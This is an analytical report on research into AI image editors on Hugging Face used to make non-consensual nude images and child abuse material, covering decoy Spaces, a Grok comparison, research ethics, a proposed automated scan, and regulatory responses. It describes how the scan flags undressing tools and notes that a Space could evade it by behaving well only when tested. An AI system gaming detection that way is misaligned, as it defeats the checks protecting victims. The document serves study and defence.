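The figure on minors is based on just 53 requests, the only whole number that fits the published, rounded percentages. None of them produced a picture, but Bouchaud and Semenzin point out that the results would have been child sexual abuse material if an editor had fulfilled the requests.

Those 53 requests are 4.9% of all submissions, but the August note reports that children were the targets in "up to 4.5% of cases". That would be 49 requests if "cases" means all submissions, or 35 or 36 if it means only the sexual ones. Neither document explains the difference. The researchers may have rechecked some of the ages, but this is a guess.

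In one example Bouchaud and Semenzin give, the user uploaded a photo of a clothed girl and asked for her to be naked. In the other, the user described a child in words. The category therefore seems to include requests for pictures of invented children as well as attempts to undress children in photos. The definition of CSAM covers both, but only the attempts to undress children necessarily involve a photo of a particular child. The researchers do not report how many requests were of each kind.

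Errors about age could considerably change the count of 53 requests involving minors. According to the published figures, about 736 sexual requests did not target a minor. If Gemma wrongly labelled even 2% of requests about adults as involving minors, that would account for roughly 15 of the 53. It could also have labelled some older teenagers as adults, which would make the true number higher. The hand check may have caught both kinds of error, but without an error rate the figure remains approximate.

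The number of people who made these 53 requests is also unknown. Each could have come from a different person, or one person could have sent most of them. The requests show that at least one person tried to make such material with an ordinary-looking image editor, but not how common such users are.

### These were not Hugging Face's biggest Spaces

AI Forensics recorded requests only on its own decoy Spaces. MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content, report finds* (2026) wrongly places them "in the biggest Hugging Face spaces".

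The mistake probably comes from AI Forensics' project page, which mentions existing Spaces and the group's own Spaces in the same sentence, then lists their results together.

Because the requests came from decoys, the 73% covers only people who happened to find a few new and unknown editors in one week. Requests from the biggest Spaces would have covered a large share of the image editing on Hugging Face.

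Bouchaud told WIRED that "people are using Hugging Face for that", meaning non-consensual intimate imagery. People did try to make such images with the decoys. Many similar requests would probably succeed on working editors, since seven of the nine prominent models undressed the woman in the test picture when asked.

### Is 73% a lower bound?

Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that 73% is a lower bound on the explicit content "such spaces actually process", because they did not market their decoys for adult use. This is convincing for Spaces that advertise undressing, which surely attract a higher share of sexual requests. But for ordinary image editors, 73% would be a lower bound only if the decoys' visitors were no more interested in sexual edits than other editors' visitors, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

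A new Space could receive an unusually high share of sexual requests, because people with an everyday task, such as removing a background, may prefer a popular Space, a phone app or a mainstream chatbot. People who want to make a nude image of a classmate have fewer options, and may try one unfamiliar editor after another.

Error messages could also have inflated the share of undressing requests. A person whose undressing request fails may suspect a filter and try again in different words, while someone whose background removal fails may go elsewhere. Each new wording could count as another submission, and without account data, the researchers could not link these attempts to one person.

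A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $s$ be the share of requests that are sexual. Suppose each visitor makes only one type of request, and that those who make sexual requests send $r$ times as many on average as the others. The share of visitors who make sexual requests is then

$$u=\frac{s}{s+r(1-s)}$$

If everyone sent the same number of requests, people who made sexual requests would be 73% of visitors ($u = s = 0.73$). They would be 57% if they each sent twice as many requests as other visitors, 47% if they sent three times as many, and 84% if they sent half as many.

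Removing duplicates may also have skewed the share. The researchers had no accounts to compare, so they could only have compared the submissions, and they do not describe how. If they matched only the text, twenty people who each asked to "remove background" would count once, while one person who worded an abusive request in twenty ways would count twenty times. But short, common requests to undress someone would also merge, so the overall effect is uncertain.

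Some of the visitors may have been scripts. Bouchaud and Faddoul note that outsiders can query most image-editing Spaces automatically. A script searching many Spaces for one that will undress people would have looked like any other user in the logs.

The decoys may have understated demand. The notice about personal information and rights could have put some people off. A cautious visitor might also have tested the editor on a harmless picture first, got an error and left before making their real request. And because the decoys never worked, nobody had a reason to return or recommend them, as they might with a working editor that undresses people.

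Random error is a smaller problem. If every request had come from a different person, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be under three percentage points. If each person had sent five requests of the same type, it would be about six points. It would be much wider if a few people had sent hundreds of requests between them. Even a narrow margin would apply only to the kind of visitor the decoys attracted.

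The 73% is therefore best treated as a result for these decoys in that week. The share for ordinary image editors on Hugging Face could be lower or higher, but it would have to be far lower for the problem to be negligible. Even at a third of the decoys' rate, almost one request in four would be sexual.

### Were the people real, and had they agreed?

The decoys recorded what users wanted done to a picture, but not whether the person in it was real or had agreed. Some users may have uploaded photos of themselves or a consenting partner, or AI-generated pictures of people who do not exist.

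Bouchaud and Semenzin partly concede this, writing that it is unclear how many of the people in the requests were real. Yet they conclude that the users behind such requests were "highly likely" to have been trying to make non-consensual content of a real person, on the grounds that the users probably thought the editor worked. That supports the view that the users wanted the picture, but not that the person was real or had not consented. The August note calls the submissions "NCII requests" without mentioning the uncertainty about how many of the people were real.

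It is still reasonable to think many of the 655 requests were for NCII. Nearly all the people shown were women, and some of the requests were degrading in ways few people would choose for a picture of themselves. WIRED also mentions earlier leaks from image-generation services that showed users making explicit pictures of people they knew. But none of this evidence shows what percentage of the requests were for NCII, and the number could be well below 655.

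These doubts matter much less for the requests that targeted minors, because the results would have been CSAM either way.

### How the results compare with the Grok study

AI Forensics had better evidence about consent in its January 2026 study of Grok, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), because people use that chatbot in public on X. Bouchaud analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok made, all dating from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and did not select either sample by content. Google's Gemini classified the images, and a manual check of 100 of them confirmed its figures on attire and gender.

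| | Grok study | Decoy Spaces |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | 20,000 images that Grok made | 1,081 requests, none of them fulfilled |
| People behind them | 8,500 users | Unknown |
| Sexual content | 53% of images showed people in minimal attire | 73% of requests were sexual |
| Women | 81% of the people in minimal attire | 95% of the people whom users sought to sexualise |
| Minors | 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, in any clothing | 4.9% of requests were sexual and targeted a minor |
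| Well-known people | 6% of images | 3.6% of requests |

The 53% and 73% figures measure different things. Minimal attire includes bikinis and underwear, so images in that category aren't necessarily explicit. The Grok sample also excludes requests that Grok refused, so it reflects Grok's safeguards as well as what users wanted. By 13 and 14 January, after X had limited image generation to paying subscribers, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' policy brief. The brief suggests that X had added some safeguards by then, and users' tastes are unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks.

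The posts suggest that most users were not editing pictures of themselves. About 95% of the mentions of Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies someone else had written the original post. These figures cover all mentions, not just the roughly one quarter or more that asked for an image, but they are still more informative about consent than anything the decoys recorded. Bouchaud also estimated from profile pictures and first names that about 83% of the users who asked for images were men, although most profiles had no visible face or first name.

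The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) supports the main Grok result. It estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. In AI Forensics' sample, women in minimal attire appeared in roughly 43% of the images. The definitions and dates differ somewhat, but the similar figures make it less likely that AI Forensics drew an unusual sample. Nobody has published a comparable check on the decoys.

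The figures on minors differ most. Gemini's 2% would be about 400 images, but that includes people who looked 18, who are adults, and people in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud examined this group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The decoys' 4.9% is over thirty times that. Grok's refusals may explain part of the gap. Privacy may be another reason, since requests to Grok on X appear under the user's account name, while requests typed into a Space seem private.

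The findings of both studies can be exaggerated. In *Position*, a paper arguing that deepfake researchers neglect NCII, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) cite the Grok study as showing that undressing people without consent is Grok's "majority use case". The study did not show this, because many people use Grok without asking for images, and a picture of someone in a bikini isn't necessarily an undressed photo of a person who objected.

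### Was it ethical to run the decoys?

The users did not know they were taking part in research, so they could not agree to it. The researchers had good reason not to tell them, because people who want to undress someone without consent would be unlikely to do so in front of a researcher. The study probably did the users little harm, since they lost only a little time and the researchers kept no account or device data that could identify them. The decoys did not encourage abuse, because nothing about them suggested nudity and the site already offered working editors.

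The people in the photos had even less say, since they had not visited the Space and may never learn that someone uploaded their picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin stress that no user can be identified from the data, but a photo of a face can identify the person in it. The notice did not help these people much either, because it relied on uploaders to behave well. The most serious gap in the researchers' account of the ethics is that they do not explain whether they kept the pictures, how they protected them or when they would delete them.

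AI Forensics recorded nothing about users, which protected the privacy of people who wanted to restore a family photo but also meant it could not identify those who asked for CSAM. It could still have reported the requests that targeted minors to a hotline. In January, after finding suspected images of minors in 2,000 conversations with Grok, it alerted French regulators and Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of CSAM. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not mention reporting the decoys' logs in the same way, though they did share their findings with Hugging Face before publication.

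AI Forensics does not mention an outside ethics review either. By contrast, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* reports that a university committee approved its study, which only analysed information about models and did not collect anyone's photos. Before anyone uploaded a picture, an outside reviewer could have asked AI Forensics what would happen to the uploads.

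Qiwei and colleagues recommend that researchers studying AI-generated NCII protect their staff from secondary trauma and involve experts on sexual violence from the design stage. AI Forensics followed the first recommendation at least in part by using Gemma for most of the reading. Its report does not mention outside experts on sexual violence.

The researchers also took some legal risk. Faddoul told Ströbele Romero that AI Forensics often relies on "unconventional and adversarial methods", and that the European Commission doesn't protect it from the legal consequences. He wants a safe harbour, a rule to protect public-interest research. Such a rule could also set conditions, such as how researchers must store pictures of people who never agreed to take part.

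Publishing the report could lead more people to the tools. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge this, but argue that silence would do more harm, since people already use the tools at scale and the public is unaware of it. The decoy editors give this argument some support. They were unadvertised and never worked, but still attracted over a hundred sexual requests a day, so evidently many of the people who want such tools don't need a report to find them. AI Forensics also gave Hugging Face advance notice and did not name the nine models it tested.

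The report was less cautious with the requests themselves. It warns readers about explicit text, then quotes a dozen requests word for word, including two about children. Bouchaud and Semenzin wanted to show that many requests were degrading as well as explicit. A general description would have made that fair point without repeating the abuse.

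## What did AI Forensics recommend, and would it work?

In its July report, AI Forensics asked Hugging Face only for "better moderation". In August it proposed an automatic test to find Spaces that can undress people in images. The test would probably find many of them, but AI Forensics has not published the error rates needed to say what share. The test also would not stop anyone from downloading a model and running it on their own computer.

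The July report has no list of recommendations. Bouchaud and Semenzin want moderation that prevents people from generating NCII and CSAM, but they do not specify who should do it or how. Their only example is code in which a Space runs the Safety Checker on each picture before showing it to the user. A Space author could add a check like this, or Hugging Face could require one or run its own.

### Did AI Forensics ask for filters across the whole site?

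Press accounts differ on what AI Forensics recommended. ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, says AI Forensics urged the site to strengthen its moderation, which goes no further than the report. *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026), from the Spanish news agency Europa Press, is much more specific, saying that AI Forensics recommends central filters on prompts, uploaded photos, and the resulting images and videos, so that safety does not depend on each user or developer. It adds that Bouchaud thinks the site could easily filter inputs and outputs.

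Neither the report, the project page nor the August technical note contains this recommendation. Europa Press may have inferred it from Bouchaud's comments to WIRED, which it quotes. Bouchaud complained that Hugging Face had no platform-level safeguards and that most developers chose not to add their own. Bouchaud therefore probably favours central filters, but AI Forensics has not published a proposal for them, and the one system it has built has a different purpose.

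### Is a filter across the whole site technically possible?

Hugging Face has reportedly said that it is technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across its site. This account is second-hand. It comes from Senator Hassan's letter for the Joint Economic Committee, in which she cites WIRED and asks the company what the technical obstacles are.

Bouchaud and Faddoul respond to the argument, which they don't attribute to anyone, that nobody can moderate Spaces because they consist of arbitrary code written by users. Spaces do consist of such code, and *Hugging (Evil) Face*, by the security blogger juppytt, lists the freedom to upload any kind of app as a weakness in their design.

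That freedom makes input moderation especially hard to centralise. One Space may have a text box, another a menu, and a third only an upload button that triggers an instruction the author wrote into the code. A central filter would have to identify the prompt in each request, and instructions already in the code would never reach it. Output moderation avoids this problem because the app has to send the picture to the user, but the filter would still have to recognise the picture in whatever form the app sends it.

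Bouchaud and Faddoul answer that most of these apps have a common structure. They count 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces, or about 46, as running on Gradio, an open-source framework for building AI demos. A developer writes a function and lists its inputs and outputs, and Gradio builds the web page around it. Gradio also creates an interface that lets other programs send the app a picture and an instruction, much as a visitor would.

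This is good evidence that an outsider can automatically test most of the prominent image-editing Spaces, but weaker evidence that Hugging Face could filter what every user does.

| | Capability scan | Filter on every request |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | A picture and prompt chosen by the tester | Every user's pictures and prompts |
| When it runs | Occasionally, such as when a Space changes | Every time anyone uses a Space |
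| Who can run it | Hugging Face or an outsider | Hugging Face or the Space author |
| What it achieves | Identifies Spaces that can produce NCII | Blocks individual requests or pictures |
| Effect on privacy | Examines nothing that users upload | Has to examine what users upload |

Hugging Face could therefore be right that it can't filter every Space, even if AI Forensics is right that it can test most of them. But a filter could be useful without covering the whole site. Gradio apps describe their inputs and outputs in a standard way, which should make the finished image easier for a filter to find. Hugging Face has owned Gradio since 2021, so it could build an output filter into the framework and turn it on by default. Developers who wanted to offer undressing could remove the filter or use other software, but those who had never thought about safeguards would get one automatically. Nobody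 has published a test of this approach.

The 83% may not hold for less prominent Spaces. "Trending" is also a different ranking from the two that AI Forensics used in July.

### How the capability scan works

Bouchaud and Semenzin announced the scan on 5 August 2026, in an update to their project page. They called automatic detection "technically feasible" and said that deploying such a system would be a "substantial mitigation" of the risks they had documented. The technical note describes the checks but does not specify the test picture or the prompt. In outline, the method works like this:

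1. A program sends a Space a picture of a clothed person and asks for an edit that would undress them.
2. A face-recognition model measures how closely the face in the result matches the face in the original.
3. A second model measures how sexual the result is.
4. The program flags the Space if both scores are high enough.

Call the original picture $x$ and the result $y$. The face-recognition model, $g$, turns the face in each picture into a vector. The face score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, the same measure of similarity that the Safety Checker uses:

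$$s_{\text{face}}=\frac{g(x)\cdot g(y)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}$$

If $s_{\text{sex}}$ is the score for sexual content, the program flags the Space when

$$s_{\text{face}}\ge\tau_{\text{face}}\quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{sex}}\ge\tau_{\text{sex}}$$

where the two values of $\tau$ are thresholds that the tester chooses.

Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest computing the face score with ArcFace, an open-source model, or DeepFace, a software library for comparing faces. Developers train face-recognition models to give similar vectors to different photos of one person and dissimilar vectors to photos of different people. Changing the lighting or expression should therefore lower the score much less than changing the person.

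They suggest two ways of measuring sexual content. NudeNet detects particular body parts, so it mainly picks up nudity. A classifier built on CLIP, the network behind the Safety Checker, classifies the whole picture, so it is more likely to detect a sexual pose or situation.

The scan avoids the main weakness of the July code review, which could not detect safeguards outside a Space's code. According to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026), the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company that runs the model can all be different parties. The scan checks the output, so it works regardless of which of them added a safeguard. If an outside service blocks the edit, the Space passes. However, a Space would also pass if it crashed or made the wrong edit, so a pass does not prove that it is safe.

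### Three results the scan might get

The scores below are invented, and the example sets both thresholds at 0.5. Real thresholds depend on the models used.

| Result | Face score | Sexual content score | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same face, nude | 0.90 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Different face, nude | 0.15 | 0.95 | No |
| Same face, clothed but sexualised | 0.90 | 0.10 from a nudity detector, 0.60 from a broader classifier | Depends on the classifier |

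The first result is the typical case of nudification. Many editors redraw the body and leave the face nearly untouched, so the face score will often be very high and the exact threshold won't matter much.

In the second, the Space has produced a nude picture of somebody else. A nudity filter would block it, but the scan does not flag it because nobody could recognise the original person from the face. This follows from AI Forensics' definition of NCII and its acceptance of consensual sexual content. But someone who knows the victim might still recognise a tattoo, a bedroom or the rest of the photo. A Space that redraws a face badly could also get it right on the next attempt.

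A body-part detector would probably miss the kind of picture in the third result, which some users of the decoy Spaces wanted. A broader classifier might catch it, but would also be more likely to flag an ordinary beach photo. A scan that uses only nudity prompts won't reveal whether a Space would make other kinds of sexualised picture.

### What the technical note concedes and what it omits

Bouchaud and Faddoul write that their approach is "not foolproof". They acknowledge that the threshold for matching faces is arbitrary. The scan will miss Spaces that alter the face slightly but leave the person recognisable if the threshold is too high, and may treat a stranger with similar features as the same person if it is too low. They also accept that definitions of sexualised content vary, and expect to refine the method as others find ways round it.

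Evasion could be a serious problem if Hugging Face penalised Spaces based on the scan. An author who learned what the test looked like could make the Space behave well only when tested. Varying the test's pictures and wording, and running it at unpredictable times, would make this harder.

The scan also can't detect sexual images of celebrities that a model makes without an uploaded photo, because there is no original face to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding software that recognises celebrities. Their decoys provide no evidence about how often people make such images without a photo. Few of the requests concerned public figures, but the decoys were image editors, so they mostly attracted people who had a photo to edit. Someone who wants a sexual picture of an actress can use a Space that generates images from text.

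The note's biggest omission is a measure of the scan's accuracy. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that the scan found "multiple" Spaces capable of undressing people, but not how many it tested, how many it flagged or how often it was wrong. The scan works at least sometimes, but readers can't tell whether it found most of the capable Spaces or only a few. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) tested its classifier for CSAM images offline and in live use, and published a model card in November with sections on precision and known limitations.

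Tools for related tasks make enough mistakes to matter at large scale. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reports on a study of more than twenty automated methods for finding pictures of children in AI training data. The methods detected about 94% of them, which the researchers judged too few for datasets of billions of images. That figure doesn't apply to nudification, but a filter on every request would also have to judge so many pictures that even a small error rate would let through many abusive ones. A scan has to judge far fewer results, and a person can check the ones it flags.

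### How often would the scan be right?

The accuracy of the flags also depends on how many Spaces can undress people in the first place. Here is an invented example. Suppose there are 1,000 image-editing Spaces, of which 100 can undress people. The scan catches 90% of those, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- It correctly flags 90 of the 100 capable Spaces and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 45 of the 900 others.
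- It flags 135 in total, and 90 of these flags, or 67%, are correct.

In general, if a fraction $p$ of Spaces are capable, the scan catches a fraction $s$ of them and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the others, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

With the same invented error rates, the share changes greatly with the number of capable Spaces:

| Capable Spaces per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
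|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

The number of Spaces that can undress people in photos is unknown. Seven of the nine prominent models in the July test undressed the woman in the picture, which suggests that this ability is common among prominent image editors. If so, even a mediocre classifier would be right about most of the prominent editors it flagged. Its flags would be less reliable in a scan of every Space that outputs pictures, since many of those do not edit photos at all.

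Testing each Space several times would catch more of the capable ones, because image generation is partly random, but it would also cause more false alarms. Suppose the scan in the example made three independent attempts and flagged a Space if any of the results looked like NCII. It would catch nearly all 100 capable Spaces, but the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 14%, since $1-0.95^3\approx 0.14$, and it would wrongly flag about 128 Spaces instead of 45.

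False alarms would be a serious problem if Hugging Face removed every flagged Space automatically, but a reviewer could correct most of them in seconds by looking at the picture. Missed Spaces are harder to correct, because nobody would know to review them.

The scan would not need much computing power either. If each test took a minute of processor time, testing 1,000 Spaces would take about 17 hours. Hugging Face would have to repeat the test when a Space's code or model changed, but this would still be a small job for a company that lends processors to the public for free.

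### What should Hugging Face do with a flagged Space?

The scan shows what a Space can do, but not why its author published it or how people use it. It would flag both a Space built to undress women and a general editor that people use to restore family photos. More than a quarter of the requests to the decoy Spaces were for everyday edits like this. If Hugging Face removed every Space the scan flagged, it might lose most of its prominent image editors. Removal therefore makes sense only for Spaces that advertise undressing or have no other obvious use.

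For a general editor, requiring the tool's author to moderate its output would be more proportionate. The author could use a nudity filter such as the Safety Checker, or adapt AI Forensics' two scores to check each picture before the user sees it. Using the two scores would still allow nude pictures of invented people and would interfere less with legitimate sexual content.

Neither filter can detect whether the person in a photo has agreed to the edit, so a woman editing her own photo would get the same error as someone uploading a picture of a colleague. The two-score filter might also block someone restoring an old nude photograph, because the face matches and the result is nude. Checking whether the original was also nude could prevent this, but it would let people make other sexual edits to nude photos. The scan does not have this problem with nude originals, because the tester chooses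 a picture of a clothed person.

These drawbacks for consenting adults are real, but they seem small compared with the harm of making non-consensual images easy to produce. People with a legitimate reason for a nude edit could still download a model and run it themselves. It would be more worrying if Hugging Face centrally inspected every prompt and upload, since users may submit private pictures for ordinary reasons. Testing Spaces first and requiring filters only where needed would avoid much of that intrusion.

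Defenders of open-source AI, according to The Next Web, argue that safeguards belong in the model and the law. They say that holding a host responsible for what users do would also make GitHub, a site for sharing code, or any cloud provider responsible. This argument is reasonable for stored files but weaker for Spaces, where Hugging Face often supplies the processors that make the picture. Hassan's letter quotes Bouchaud telling WIRED that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not exempt the company from responsibility. The letter also cites a 2025 article on audio deepfakes by Bao Kham Chau and George He, who argue that companies controlling AI infrastructure should take reasonable steps once they learn of harmful activity. A scan would give Hugging Face that knowledge about particular Spaces.

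### Downloaded models escape the scan

Controls on Spaces don't affect models that people have already downloaded. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of publicly available deepfake generators, describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computing power than retraining a whole model because it trains only a small add-on. If Hugging Face removed a Space, its users could still get the model and perhaps an add-on that makes it better at producing sexual images.

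This limits what the scan could achieve, but the scan could still be useful. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that people typically generate such images on cloud services rather than on their own computers. If the Spaces they used disappeared, some would move to other websites or to bots shared in abusive Telegram groups, and nobody has measured how many would give up.

Hugging Face has previously made a model harder to use without removing its files. In 2022 it switched off the browser demo of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the forum 4chan, but people could still download the model. It later blocked access to the files too.

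Checking models before anyone can download them would go further than scanning Spaces. *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a July 2026 press release on WebWire, describes a way to do this for CSAM. Researchers at MIT and Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, developed the method because American law forbids generating CSAM even to test a model. For the same reason, AI Forensics can't lawfully use its scan to check whether a Space would undress a child.

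The researchers' method checks a LoRA add-on without producing a picture. They feed random numbers into a model fitted with the add-on, record how the add-on changes the calculations at several points inside the model, and average the results. In tests on variations of three types of model, the method identified every add-on specialised for CSAM. A host could use it to remove such add-ons or reject them at upload.

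The perfect score is encouraging, but it does not mean the method would catch every dangerous model on Hugging Face. It looks for add-ons specialised for abuse, while a general image editor may be able to undress people without one. The researchers also tested it for CSAM and other harmful imagery, not for nudification of adults. A host would need a second check for ordinary editors that lack safeguards, and neither check would affect copies that people had already downloaded.

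## How did Hugging Face and public authorities respond?

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards when AI Forensics published its findings, and said it was working on the problem. Within two days, the European Commission said it was examining the findings, a US senator sent the company questions, and a French official referred the matter to three authorities. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced an outcome of the French referral.

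Journalists had already reported in 2025 that Hugging Face hosted thousands of models of real people, many meant for pornography. The company removed some of the models that journalists sent it but left others online, and a year later the site still hosted many more.

### How banned models moved to Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors. It waited a short time before removing them, and some users began copying them to Hugging Face. By July 2025 Hugging Face hosted over 5,000 copies, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

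Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, helped the reporter find the copies with a list of deleted models. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so roughly a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face by then. The share may have grown since, because users were still copying models, and they may also have copied some to other sites.

The uploaders gave the copies generic names, so visitors could not tell from a model's page whom it depicted, and moderators would have found the copies hard to spot. But the researchers' list included each model's hash, a code calculated from the file's contents that stays the same when the file is renamed. Hugging Face could have used these hashes to find exact copies automatically, though not altered ones.

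Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether and how it planned to moderate the models. Not all of them clearly broke its rules. The content policy banned sexual content made without consent, but it did not explicitly ban models of real people, which can have legitimate uses. For example, someone might use the two copied models of Vladimir Putin for satire. However, the vast majority depicted female celebrities, and Civitai's users had made NCII with such models.

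### What did the company remove in 2025?

Transformer followed up about a week later with models whose purpose was much harder to dispute because many had sexually explicit file names. One was for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been online for almost five months.

Shortly before publishing, Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed some of them. Several others were still available, including a video model of the same actress whose description referred to a film released when she was 15.

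Much of the material seemed to come from a few accounts. Closing those accounts, or at least reviewing all their uploads, would have been an efficient way to catch more of it. Hugging Face had not banned the most prolific uploaders by 24 July, and Transformer quickly found many similar models from the same users.

Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Transformer that "our team is always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines". She said this included content people reported directly, and asked anyone who knew of such content to report it on the site or by email. She did not respond when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for these models itself or relying on others to find them.

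The statement is the company's clearest public position, but it predates the AI Forensics report by a year and concerns stored models rather than Spaces. In a 2024 article for Teen Vogue, Hugging Face executives called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" and argued that "responsibility lies with society as a whole."

### How many models of real people were there?

*Deepfakes on Demand*, by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, has the best count from this period of downloadable models intended to depict identifiable people. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face and found almost 35,000, which users had downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022.

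Most of the models were on Civitai, so the total says little about the scale of the problem on Hugging Face. The researchers had two ways of finding them:

1. On Civitai, they collected every model with the site's "Celebrity" tag.
2. On both sites, they searched for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux, another popular family of image models, in the name. They removed rarely downloaded models and plain copies of the original ones, which left 5,158 on Hugging Face and 10,191 on Civitai. They then judged from each model's name and description whether it was meant to depict a real person.

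The second method would have missed models with names like "Test model", which users gave to many of the later copies on Hugging Face to disguise them. The researchers also gathered their data before Civitai's ban sent thousands of models to Hugging Face. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how many of these models the site hosted by the time AI Forensics studied it.

The study's best-known figure is that 96% of the models targeted women. It comes from a closer analysis of about 2,000 of the 35,000 models, in which the researchers inferred each person's gender from the name. Mistakes in those inferences are unlikely to change the overall result much. The decoy Spaces produced a similar share, with women making up 95% of the people whom users tried to sexualise.

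The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they judged what the models were for from their names, tags and descriptions. Many of these suggested that a model was meant for sexual content, but a model of a real person can also produce ordinary portraits. The number of downloads is an equally rough measure of harm, because someone who downloaded a model could have made anywhere from zero to thousands of sexual images with it.

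The researchers found that making a LoRA add-on for one person could take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. If a host deletes such an add-on only after someone reports it, the host may soon have to delete a replacement.

### What had changed by June 2026?

Hugging Face had made some progress a year later, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. The model based on the teenage-looking actress was gone, and the company had removed some or all of the content from the accounts in the earlier investigation, though most of those accounts still appeared to exist.

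The site still hosted many other add-ons for making sexual images of famous women, including some who became famous as teenagers. One user had posted more than a dozen that targeted people in and around politics, including members of Congress and a senior American judge. None of these had an age restriction. Transformer again sent the company a list of links and received no comment before publishing on 25 June.

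Two explanations fit this record. Hugging Face may have relied mainly on reports, removing what journalists sent and missing the rest. Or it may have looked for such models itself but found too few, since the site holds millions of models and uploaders hide what theirs are for. The second explanation is less convincing for add-ons with explicit file names, which a simple text search could find.

AI Forensics collected its samples of Spaces on the day Transformer's article came out. The article covered add-ons, while AI Forensics tested general image editors. An add-on for making nude pictures of one actress clearly breaks Hugging Face's content policy, and the company can delete it without affecting legitimate users. Deleting a general image editor that will undress people would affect those users. Better enforcement of the existing policy would have helped with the add-ons, but the editors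 need safeguards that Hugging Face did not clearly require.

### What has Hugging Face said and done since?

Bouchaud and Semenzin shared their findings with Hugging Face before publishing them on 28 July, so that the company could act first and they could include some of its feedback. They do not say how long before publication they did this, or which parts of the report reflect the company's feedback.

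Hugging Face's response to the published findings is known mainly from Senator Hassan's letter for the Joint Economic Committee, which cites WIRED. Hassan wrote that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working to address this. She quoted only the word "gap", so the rest may not be the company's exact wording.

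If the paraphrase is accurate, "some developers" is an understatement. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics reviewed had output moderation in their code, so most developers lacked safeguards unless safeguards outside the code were very common.

The paraphrase also attributes the gap in filtering to developers. It is unclear whether Hugging Face planned to require filters or only encourage them, and a developer who wants to offer nudification would ignore encouragement. Even if the company cannot filter the whole site, it could refuse to host image editors that lack filters.

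A scan that Bouchaud and Semenzin announced on 5 August, eight days after the report came out, found several capable Spaces still online. The scan does not show whether Hugging Face acted later.

Later evidence about Hugging Face's enforcement concerns models marketed for cyberattacks rather than nudification tools. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the company had removed one such model but left similar ones online without explaining why.

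### The French referral and the European Commission

Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, referred AI Forensics' findings to the European Commission, Pharos and Arcom, as Loupia reported on 30 July. Pharos is the French police service that takes reports of illegal online content. Arcom regulates the media in France and has responsibilities for online platforms.

A referral is a request for an authority to look into something. It does not mean that the authority has found a violation or opened a case. AI Forensics' evidence would be of limited use to the police, because the model test had no real victim and the decoys logged nothing that identified users. To find the people whose requests targeted minors, the police would need other records, such as any that Hugging Face kept.

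The findings are more useful to a regulator, which can ask whether a platform's safeguards are adequate without identifying individual users. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it was examining the findings. The Commission pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and to parts of the AI Act due to take effect on 2 August. The EU's ban on nudification tools did not apply until December.

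The Commission's statement did not commit it to opening formal proceedings, which would be a much stronger step than examining the report. The statement came two days after the report was published, too soon for the Commission to have done much more than read it.

According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, the Digital Services Act requires platforms that moderate users' content to have procedures for removing it after a complaint. These procedures suit a model with an abusive purpose, since anyone who comes across its page can report it. They are harder to apply to an image editor, because the abusive picture appears only on the user's screen and there may be nothing on the site for anyone else to report.

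### What did Senator Hassan ask?

Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July. She is the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, its senior member from the party that does not hold the chair. She signed the letter alone and sent copies to the committee's chairman and vice chairman.

Hassan asked what safeguards the company had when the findings came out and what it had done since. Much of what she asked about cannot be measured by outsiders.

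| What Hassan asked | What was already public |
|---|---|
| How did Hugging Face review image editors before they went online? | Space authors choose whether to make a Space public |
| How does it identify and respond to prompts that break its rules? | AI Forensics found no input moderation in the code it reviewed |
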